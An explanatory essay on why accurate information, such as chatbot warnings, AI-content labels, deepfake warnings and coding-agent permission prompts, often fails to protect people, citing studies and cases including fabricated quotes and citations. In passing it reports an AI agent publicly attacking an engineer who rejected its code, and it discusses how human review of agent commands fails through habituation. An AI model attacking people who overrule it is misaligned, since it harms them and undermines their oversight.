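# Why knowing the truth often fails to protect people from AI systems

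## What information must do before it can protect anyone

A disclosure is accurate information given to people so that they can protect themselves or others. Cigarette packets and loan agreements carry disclosures, and AI products now do too. Chat services warn users near the text box that answers may be wrong, and developers publish long documents about what their models do badly. Companies and lawmakers like disclosures because they cost little and forbid nothing. But people who already know the facts about AI are sometimes harmed anyway.

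In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had publicly attacked after he rejected its code. Shambaugh pointed out that the article's quotations from him were invented. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, co-wrote the article. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), he had tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental AI tool. The tool would not process the post, which mentioned harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's own words and did not check it against the blog. Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that he was working in bed with a fever and very little sleep. Ars Technica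 retracted the article and dismissed him.

Edwards knew better than most users that ChatGPT makes things up. In April 2023 he had written a long article explaining why. The programmer Willison (2023) helped review it and recommended it to his readers in *7th April 2023*. Edwards's employer, Ars Technica, also knew the risks. In the *Editor's Note* (2026) on the retraction, its editor wrote that the site had covered the risks of overreliance on AI tools "for years". Checking the quotations would have taken minutes. This one case cannot show how often knowledge fails to protect people, because reporters who remember what they know and check their quotations do not make the news.

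Edwards's knowledge came from his own work, but most people depend on someone else to inform them. That information comes in four main forms. An identity notice is a statement that the speaker is an AI or that an AI made the content. An uncertainty statement expresses, in words, numbers or marks, how likely an AI's output is to be wrong. A model card is a document in which a developer sets out a model's uses, test results and known failures; AI companies call their longer ones system cards. An explanation is an account, meant for an overseer, of why an AI gave an answer or took an action. An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI's output or actions and stop what is wrong.

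Any of these can be vague or precise. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a general warning, because it doesn't show where the mistakes are. A coloured mark on the one sentence the model rates as doubtful is a case-specific signal.

### The chain from statement to protection

A true statement prevents harm only if several conditions all hold, and if any one fails, the person may be no safer than before.

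1. The information must reach the person. In a case that Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recount, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer while the correct information sat elsewhere on the same website.
2. The person must notice it. Someone who asks a service chatbot about a booking wants to finish a task, and people in cooperative conversation seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. A line of small grey text that never changes is a weak prompt.
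3. The person must understand and believe it. A lawyer may read that a chatbot "can make mistakes" and picture a wrong date, when the real danger is a court case that never existed.
4. The information must bear on the process that does the harm. A user who has grown attached to a companion chatbot may know perfectly well that it is software. If the attachment never rested on a mistake about that, a reminder has no mistake to correct.
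5. The person must have something they can do at bearable cost. A patient at home who learns that an AI's diagnosis may be wrong cannot run the blood test that would settle it.
6. The person must act on it when it counts. Edwards had only to reopen the blog post.

The last condition depends a lot on the circumstances of the work, though it looks like a matter of character. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, filed an expert declaration in defence of a Minnesota law against deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* excluded the declaration because it cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock usually runs the citations in his academic papers through reference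 software, but he did not do so for the declaration.

Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reproduces Hancock's own explanation of the error. He typed "[cite]" into his notes wherever he meant to add a reference later. He believes that he then pasted the notes into GPT-4o and asked for a paragraph, and that the model replaced the placeholders with invented references. Without the placeholders, nothing reminded him to add the references he had intended, one of which was to an article he had co-written. Telling him again that language models invent citations would probably have helped very little, but a mark on every reference the model supplied might have reminded him as the placeholders normally did.

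Conditions can also change with technology. The clearest example is checking whether an output is right. The time, effort and skill this takes have fallen sharply for legal citations. In a test described in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5, a model now more than a year old, searched legal databases and the web before assessing each citation. It caught every citation to a non-existent case and about 83% of altered quotations. Acting on a warning that citations may be false takes much less work for a reader with such a checker than for one who must look up each case by hand.

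Because all six conditions have to hold, losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds for 80% of the people who met the one before it. Then only $0.8^6$, or about 26%, end up protected. A notice that reached everyone and got their attention would satisfy the first two conditions, but would still protect only $0.8^4$, or about 41%. And if almost nobody meets the fourth condition, because the harm doesn't depend on what people believe, better wording and bigger type will help almost nobody.

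Information is inert when a person receives and believes it but doesn't change the behavior it should have changed. A notice that nobody reads also fails, but for a simpler reason, and it needs a different remedy.

### Becoming warier and becoming better at telling right from wrong

Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. A safeguard that replaces overreliance with underreliance has not produced appropriate reliance, but it will seem to work in a study that looks only at the AI's wrong answers.

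Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is what people do with an answer, from scepticism, which is recognising that the answer may need checking, and verification, which is the checking itself. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, reject it without having found an error, or check it and miss the error. Nearly every experiment in their review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so researchers have often had to infer how a warning affected people's thinking from what they did afterwards.

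More accurate models do not solve the problem. In an experiment covered by the same review, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and an AI model to help with them. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used whatever resources they ordinarily would. Good advice was available in many of these conversations, but it was lost between the model and the person.

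A warning can lead people to follow fewer of an AI's wrong answers in two ways. It can make them warier of every answer, so that they also follow fewer right ones, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists who study detection call the first a shift in response bias and the second a gain in sensitivity. A stricter spam filter blocks more spam but also more legitimate email, while a more accurate one blocks the spam and lets legitimate email through. General wariness can still be worthwhile when one error would be catastrophic, as with a drug dose. But when an AI is almost always right and little is at stake, wariness mostly leads people to reject correct answers.

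A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones only indirectly, by prompting them to check. The experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review fit this reasoning. Spearing and colleagues found that countermeasures centred on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Cabrera and colleagues instead gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, those people got better at catching errors and relied on the system more appropriately. Unlike a general warning, such descriptions give readers a reason to treat some answers differently from others, though the evidence for them is still thin.

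### No effect, a partial effect and a harmful effect

The complaint that a disclosure "does not work" can refer to any of three results, and each calls for a different response.

A disclosure may have no effect. Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and showed others no notice. They found no difference in how the two groups took the AI's diagnostic advice, though this does not prove that the notice had no effect.

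A partial effect is easy to misreport as a failure. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. A critic could truthfully write that people still trusted wrong answers despite the sources, but a designer needs to know how much that reliance fell. A notice that prevents one bad decision in four may be well worth having if it takes only a line of text, but inadequate if the other three are fatal.

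Information can also do harm. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People who saw explanations also rated the responses more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a disclosure, because here it rose along with reliance on incorrect answers.

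### The case against disclosure and the case for it

Psychologists found the same mixed results long before chatbots. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed research on what they called mental contamination, in which an influence that a person does not want, and may not be aware of, distorts their judgment. According to the long extracts in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), learning of the influence removed the distortion in some studies and left it unchanged in others. Sometimes people corrected too little, and sometimes too much. For instance, people tend to rate a stranger as kinder when the idea of kindness is already on their mind. Those who realised that the idea had come to them for an arbitrary reason often overcorrected and rated the stranger as less kind. Applied to AI, this kind of overcorrection would be underreliance.

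Santos and Gendler (2014) express the doubt more bluntly in *Knowing is Half the Battle*. They argue that knowing is much less than half the battle, and they call the belief that it is half the "G. I. Joe Fallacy", after the children's cartoon that ended its public service announcements with that slogan. For example, a shopper who knows that $19.99 is practically $20.00 still feels that it is a better deal. The essay is short and polemical, and other researchers have since disputed some of the findings it relies on, including the claim that judges grant parole more readily after a meal. It also moves quickly from what people feel to what they do. A safeguard only needs to change what shoppers do, and they may learn to ignore the feeling that a price is a bargain even if the feeling persists.

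Newer evidence supports a milder conclusion. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, gathered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students and found that training slightly reduced biased answers, by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. The trials were of doubtful quality, and few show whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom. According to the team's informal account, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, making decisions and getting immediate feedback on them helped most. Games worked better than lectures, and training hardly reduced confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for what one already believes. A one-line notice offers neither practice nor feedback, so it is unlikely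 to do better than these courses.

The legal case against disclosure predates current AI products and applies far beyond them. Two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, set it out in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), which is about laws that require one party to inform another. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue that legislators pass such laws for political reasons, that the businesses that must comply have their own incentives, and that the people who receive the information often cannot use it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), the pair advise policymakers to decide which problems need a serious regulatory response and then work out what would help.

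Defenders of disclosure reply that it is cheap, that it sometimes works, and that it lets adults who know the risk decide for themselves, which a ban would not. *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the two professors' book in The Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach and ignore the many situations in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work. Another review, Bubb's *TMI?*, says in its subtitle that the best architecture for disclosure "remains TBD".

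The AI experiments partly support each side. General warnings did little, much as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict. But "cannot be fixed" is too strong for sources that make an answer easier to check, or for descriptions of where a system fails, since both have improved what people did. The two professors were mainly writing about fine print and long terms that people click through, which are very different from a citation beside a doubtful claim.

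A warning is so easy to add that an organisation can put a sentence on a web page and regard the problem as dealt with, a drawback that defenders of warnings tend to overlook. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that the warning will also limit the organisation's liability, as it may hope. The tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the misleading answer. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing invented citations that they had failed to check.

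## Getting a notice seen and read

Some of the best evidence on how to get a notice read comes from cigarette packets, because researchers have randomly assigned smokers different labels and counted how many tried to quit. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, enrolled 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. For four weeks, staff put labels on the packets the smokers brought in. About half the smokers got a text warning on the side, with wording from 1985. The rest got a text warning with a picture of the harm smoking does, covering the top half of the front and back.

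Over the four weeks, 40% of the smokers whose packets had pictures tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those whose packets had only text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. That is about one extra attempt to quit for every 17 smokers, and one extra smoker who stopped for a week for every 53. The effect on any one smoker is small, but a label costs very little and reaches everyone who buys a packet.

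Smokers with pictures on their packs felt more fear, thought more about the harms and talked about them more often. But both groups gave the same estimates of how likely smoking was to harm them, so the pictures did not work by teaching people the risks. *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, describes the team's follow-up analysis, which attributes the effect to the pictures being upsetting and memorable. This is mildly encouraging for AI products. A user may already know that chatbots make mistakes, and a notice could still help by bringing the fact to mind. However, the trial changed the picture, the size and the position all at once, so designers can't tell from it which of them mattered.

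Noticing a warning doesn't always lead people to act on it. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months they bought cigarettes in ordinary American packets, blank packets, or packets with photographs such as one of a gangrenous foot. Smokers whose packets had photographs thought about quitting more often than those with ordinary packets. But by the end, 5.5% of them had gone a month without smoking, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packets, and they smoked about as much as the other groups. With fewer than 130 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found.

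### A warning on almost everything

California's Proposition 65 shows what can happen when a warning becomes too common. The 1986 law requires businesses to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to a listed chemical, according to OEHHA, the state agency that administers it. The list covers substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* puts it at 879 entries in August 2026.

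Shoppers can do very little with these warnings. The Los Angeles Times (2020) concluded that it is nearly impossible to tell whether to swap a product with a warning for one without, since either may carry high, low or no risk. One reason is that the presence of a chemical doesn't reveal how dangerous a product is. The law probably contributes too, because a company can end up in court for leaving out a required warning but loses little by adding an unnecessary one. Businesses paid $35 million in 829 settlements in 2018, and no public agency checks how many warnings they post.

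The evidence on how these warnings affect health is weak because no randomized trial has compared Californians with and without them. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, found little to no evidence that the law had changed cancer rates in the state. Cancer has many causes and can take decades to develop, so such a test could easily miss a real benefit.

Although the warnings hardly helped shoppers choose, they may have protected people by leading manufacturers to change their products. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2025 on a study in which many of the participating manufacturers said they had removed harmful ingredients from all their products, including those sold outside California. These are companies' own accounts, and companies that changed nothing had less reason to take part. But if these accounts are accurate, the warnings made some products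 safer because manufacturers preferred changing the recipe to printing the label.

### How readers and suppliers respond

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a model called the transparency action cycle, which allows for both routes. A rule compels an organisation to disclose new information. Users notice it, weigh it and act differently. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour and responds, ideally by making its product safer. The cycle can fail at any of these steps.

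A disclosure can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosures that have effects from those that are effective. In their example, shoppers read the nutrition label on biscuits and switch to a brand that is low in calories but high in saturated fat, so the label changes their behaviour without reducing heart disease.

Users act on information only if it is useful to them, they understand it, and it arrives in a form and at a time and place that suit how they already make decisions. American reports on medical errors in hospitals failed because they didn't suit how patients decide. Patients often have no warning of a hospital stay and little choice of hospital, and most ask their doctor or family anyway. Similar requirements apply to suppliers. A car maker whose design cycle lasts three or four years can't respond quickly when buyers start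 avoiding cars that roll over. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) calls a fit with the routines of both users and suppliers the most important condition for success.

Their main example was the restaurant hygiene grade. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards marked A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows, where diners would see them just before choosing. The economists Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, that diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

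That last finding has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) replaced the original five years of hospital records with data from 1983 to 2009. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, and admissions were already falling from its peak. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners' choices. By then nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted grades, and officials or commentators had cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates they identified.

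The evidence from New York's restaurant grades, which began in 2010, is similar. After 18 months, 81% of adults had seen the grade cards, and 88% of those said they considered them when choosing where to eat. Few notices are so widely seen and used. In *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. But infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties, which had no such grades. It is possible, as Firestone and Hedberg suggest, that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. The city had also changed how often it inspected restaurants and how readily it fined them, so the cards may account for only part of the decline.

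A grade that everyone reads also has to be accurate. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws, including grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York. When almost every restaurant has an A, the grade no longer helps anyone choose. A safety badge for AI products could easily become unhelpful for the same reason.

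### Warnings that stop people, and habituation

Unlike a card in a window, a browser can block the way until the user responds. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used data from Firefox and Chrome to observe more than 25 million security warnings in real use. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and a quarter of Chrome's, although many experts had believed that people simply click past such warnings.

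SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, did worse. Users continued past a third of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. WeLiveSecurity (2013) quotes the researchers' two explanations for Chrome's figure, that people were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was showing them too many invalid ones. A clearer warning would help with the first problem but would do little for the second, because a harmless site that is badly configured can trigger the same warning as an attacker.

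False alarms also make people less attentive to real ones through habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps repeating. Some of this inattention is reasonable. If one warning in a thousand is real and heeding each takes a minute, a user who heeds them all spends nearly 17 hours to avoid one attack, and many attacks are not worth that much time to avoid. But the habit persists when the stakes rise, because a warning about a bank looks just like one about a hobby forum. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised limiting the number of alerts people see.

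Design can help too. Google later rebuilt Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who made that choice by nearly 30 percentage points. After the general release, the share rose from 37% to 62%. The warning made the safe choice clear and easy, and it appeared when users had to act anyway.

### The standing line and the vanishing disclaimer

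The warning near a chatbot's text box has almost none of these advantages. It is general, never changes and never interrupts, so there is good reason to expect people to stop noticing it. Whether those who do read it rely on the chatbot any less is a separate question. The supplier's half of the action cycle is also missing. Rival chatbots carry much the same warning, so customers can't use it to pick a safer chatbot, and no company can win customers by earning a better warning.

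A warning inside the answer is harder to miss, because the user is already reading the answer. For medical questions, such warnings have almost disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only when the model said explicitly that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

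The decline in disclaimers is real, but the earlier disclaimers protected patients less than the starting figure suggests. That figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement about the model's qualifications. They tested the models through the interface for programmers, so their figures may not match what people see in consumer apps.

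They also tested models on medical images and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to reconcile with their own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Among the models tested on images, the more accurate ones tended to give fewer disclaimers. Fewer wrong answers means fewer that need a warning, but readers may also be less prepared for the errors that remain.

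Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The evidence from browsers and Proposition 65 supports adapting the disclaimer much better than it supports putting one on every answer. People who saw the same sentence under every answer about a mild cold would learn to skip it before they asked about chest pain. Some older models already varied their disclaimers this way. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo attached disclaimers to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall, but to 52% when the scan was highly suggestive of cancer.

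### Requests for permission from coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before each risky step, and a single session can produce hundreds of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported 93%.

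A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If three requests in a hundred deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused three at random. The rise from 93% could also mean that the agent improved and made fewer requests worth refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust.

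The rate also leaves out people who have turned the requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates is weaker evidence about vigilance than it seems.

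Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that the testers should have refused. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation could explain this decline, but the testers had also been working longer and may have been tired.

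Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automated check that now replaces most of the requests. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even with a fair amount of extra care, though, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands. Habituation can't be the main cause, because even fresh testers missed about five in six of them.

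Much of the rest is probably due to what the requests show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most products show a raw command on a single line. Products seldom add richer presentations, such as a preview of the changes to a file, to individual commands. Even an expert can be unable to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

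The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It let 116 through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. So people rarely caught what the check missed, at least when the dangerous request arrived in a stream of harmless ones. They might do better if they saw only a few requests a day, but this experiment didn't test that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

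### What a designer can change

Interrupting people is the most effective way to get them to read a notice, but it works less well the more often it is used. It makes sense to interrupt only for actions that are both harmful and hard to undo. This requires a system for sorting requests, which will also make mistakes. The designer has to compare what the system misses with what a person would miss on their fiftieth prompt, rather than with what an ideal reviewer would miss.

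An agent's request for approval should describe the consequence of the action. Readers can judge "Delete 340 files, with no backup", but they may not be able to judge the command that does it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone. It also describes a user who refused several requests but couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit, because it carried on using another approach. People will soon stop reading requests if refusing them changes nothing.

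Timing matters as much as wording. A chatbot could remind people to check a quotation when they copy it. At that point, Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, could still have reopened the blog post. Changing how a notice looks can also help, and Brewer and colleagues criticize the United States for leaving its packet warnings unchanged for too long. But a new colour or picture adds no information, and people can get used to that too.

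Some signs that people aren't reading are cheap to collect:

- They respond faster than anyone could read the text.
- They respond in the same way when the content changes. A planted test case, like Anthropic's dangerous command, shows this most directly.
- They catch fewer test cases the more notices they have seen.
- They switch the notice off or write rules to avoid it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.
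- Asked a minute later, they can't say what the notice was about.

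## Telling people that content was made by AI

In the European Union, identity notices are now often a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith lists the four situations it covers:

- An AI system talks to people, as a customer service chatbot or a companion app does. They must learn that it is an AI unless that is obvious, as FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation, explains.
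- An AI system generates text, images, audio or video. Its provider must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- An organisation uses AI to read people's emotions or sort them by bodily traits. It must inform them.
- Someone uses AI to make a deepfake, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI made or altered it. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

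An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the start date of these duties, according to the law firm Cobalt. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), and that date has passed. Deepfakes from before August need no label. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

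The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says these rules are meant to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" by making AI content easier to recognise. But several experiments have found that people can recognise AI content and still let it influence them.

### The same argument under different labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label makes readers harder to persuade. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. They chose policies on which few people have firm views. Each participant then read an argument written by GPT-4o and rated the policy again. The researchers told some participants that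 an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments were worded the same for all three groups.

The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Yet the labels did not significantly affect how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

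The experiment was large enough that a big effect from the AI label is unlikely. Gallegos and colleagues estimate the difference between the AI label and no label at 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may have reduced persuasion slightly, but probably by no more than about a fifth.

People's views shifted slightly less when they were told the expert was an AI rather than a human. The gap was 1.04 points, or 1.82 excluding people who did not believe their label, and neither figure was statistically significant. Older participants did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. But a law like Article 50 does not require labels on human work, so the comparison between AI-labelled and unlabelled text matters more for policy.

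The likely reason for the null result is that readers' change of mind didn't depend on who they thought had written the argument. A reader who learns that a machine wrote the case for paying student athletes still has that case in mind, and the label gives no reason to think it wrong.

These readers arguably did nothing wrong. A sound argument is just as sound when a machine writes it, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so readers who ignored the label were not misled. Authorship matters more when an argument depends on facts that readers can't check. These messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which most readers take on trust and language models sometimes invent. That is a good reason to check a message written by an AI, but participants rated the message just as accurate when they thought an AI had written it. The word "expert" in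 the label may have reassured them. Ordinary AI labels don't describe the AI as an expert.

Other experiments have found that labels do make people doubt what they read. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in the content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found lower accuracy ratings but limited effects beyond that. A regulator who measures only belief could easily overestimate a label's overall effect.

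### A confession that viewers know is fake

The argument defending readers who ignore authorship doesn't apply to deepfakes. A faked confession is no evidence of guilt, so a viewer who knows it is fake should disregard it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfake videos still influence viewers who have been warned about them. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted to taking a bribe. The researchers filmed a real version with an actor and made a fake one by swapping in another actor's face. A control group watched the real version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely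 not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The second experiment, with 275 participants, compared two warnings. A general warning asked viewers to be aware that deepfake videos exist. A specific warning said that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Some people saw these warnings before the real video, where the specific warning was false. The average guilt ratings were as follows.

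| Warning before the video | Fake confession | Real confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group, who couldn't hear the confession, gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the fake video raised ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points after the specific warning. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect ($(2.14-0.62)/(2.14+0.29) = 1.52/2.43 \approx 0.63$).

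That figure is rough because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the true share could plausibly be anything from about a third to nine tenths. The figure also depends on the measure. Clark and Lewandowsky counted the people who judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. These people made up 86.5% of those who saw the fake without a warning, 47.1% of those who got the specific warning and 10.4% of the control group. By that measure, the warning removed about half of the effect.

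Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency is not enough to negate a deepfake's influence entirely. They are right, but a politician targeted by one would still much rather viewers were warned.

The general warning lowered the guilt ratings for the fake almost as much as the specific one, but it didn't make viewers more likely to think that the video was fake. It also lowered the ratings for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, so it seems to have made viewers warier of video in general. The ratings fell more for the fake than for the real video, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the reason. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings about deepfakes because they may encourage cynicism about all video.

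Viewers can't easily make up for a vague warning by looking harder. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 2023) told people that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half chose more than one video.

The specific warning also worked when it was false. It lowered the ratings for Carter's real confession to 1.29, so a guilty official could benefit from having a genuine video labelled as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

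### Viewers who believed the warning

Some people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the fake with a specific warning agreed that it was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole group, and 28 of them still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. A third experiment, in which a video showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to having been seen eating meat, had a similar result. Of the 30 warned viewers who believed that the video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

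All these people were judging an invented person in an invented story, and the deepfake was a further fiction inside it. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction" and accept that it may explain part of the result. Audiences call a film character a murderer even though they know an actor played the part. Participants who were asked whether Carter was guilty may have answered the same way, since their answer couldn't wrong a real person and they had hardly any other information about him. Their written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but people don't always describe their reasoning accurately. If some participants were confused in this way, the warning would appear less effective than it is. A test with a real accusation would provide stronger evidence, but it would require researchers to spread a damaging lie about someone.

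### Why a known falsehood keeps its influence

Psychologists found the same pattern long before deepfakes. In the continued influence effect, misinformation continues to affect people's judgments after they have received a clear and credible correction. One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction leaves a gap in it. If the witness who named the driver in a hit-and-run turns out to be fake, people still know that someone was driving, and the only name they have is the one the fake witness gave. This explanation fits the crash better than it fits Carter's bribe, because the video was the only evidence that a bribe had been paid.

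In the first experiment of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. About a fifth of them saw no video. The others watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast claimed to have recognised the driver as a local politician. Half of these viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

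The warning clearly lowered the guilt scores, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video did. The study had about 250 people in each group, so it is stronger evidence than the Carter experiments that a warning partly works. Its weakness, like theirs, is that the case was invented. The warning also appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which few labels on social media do.

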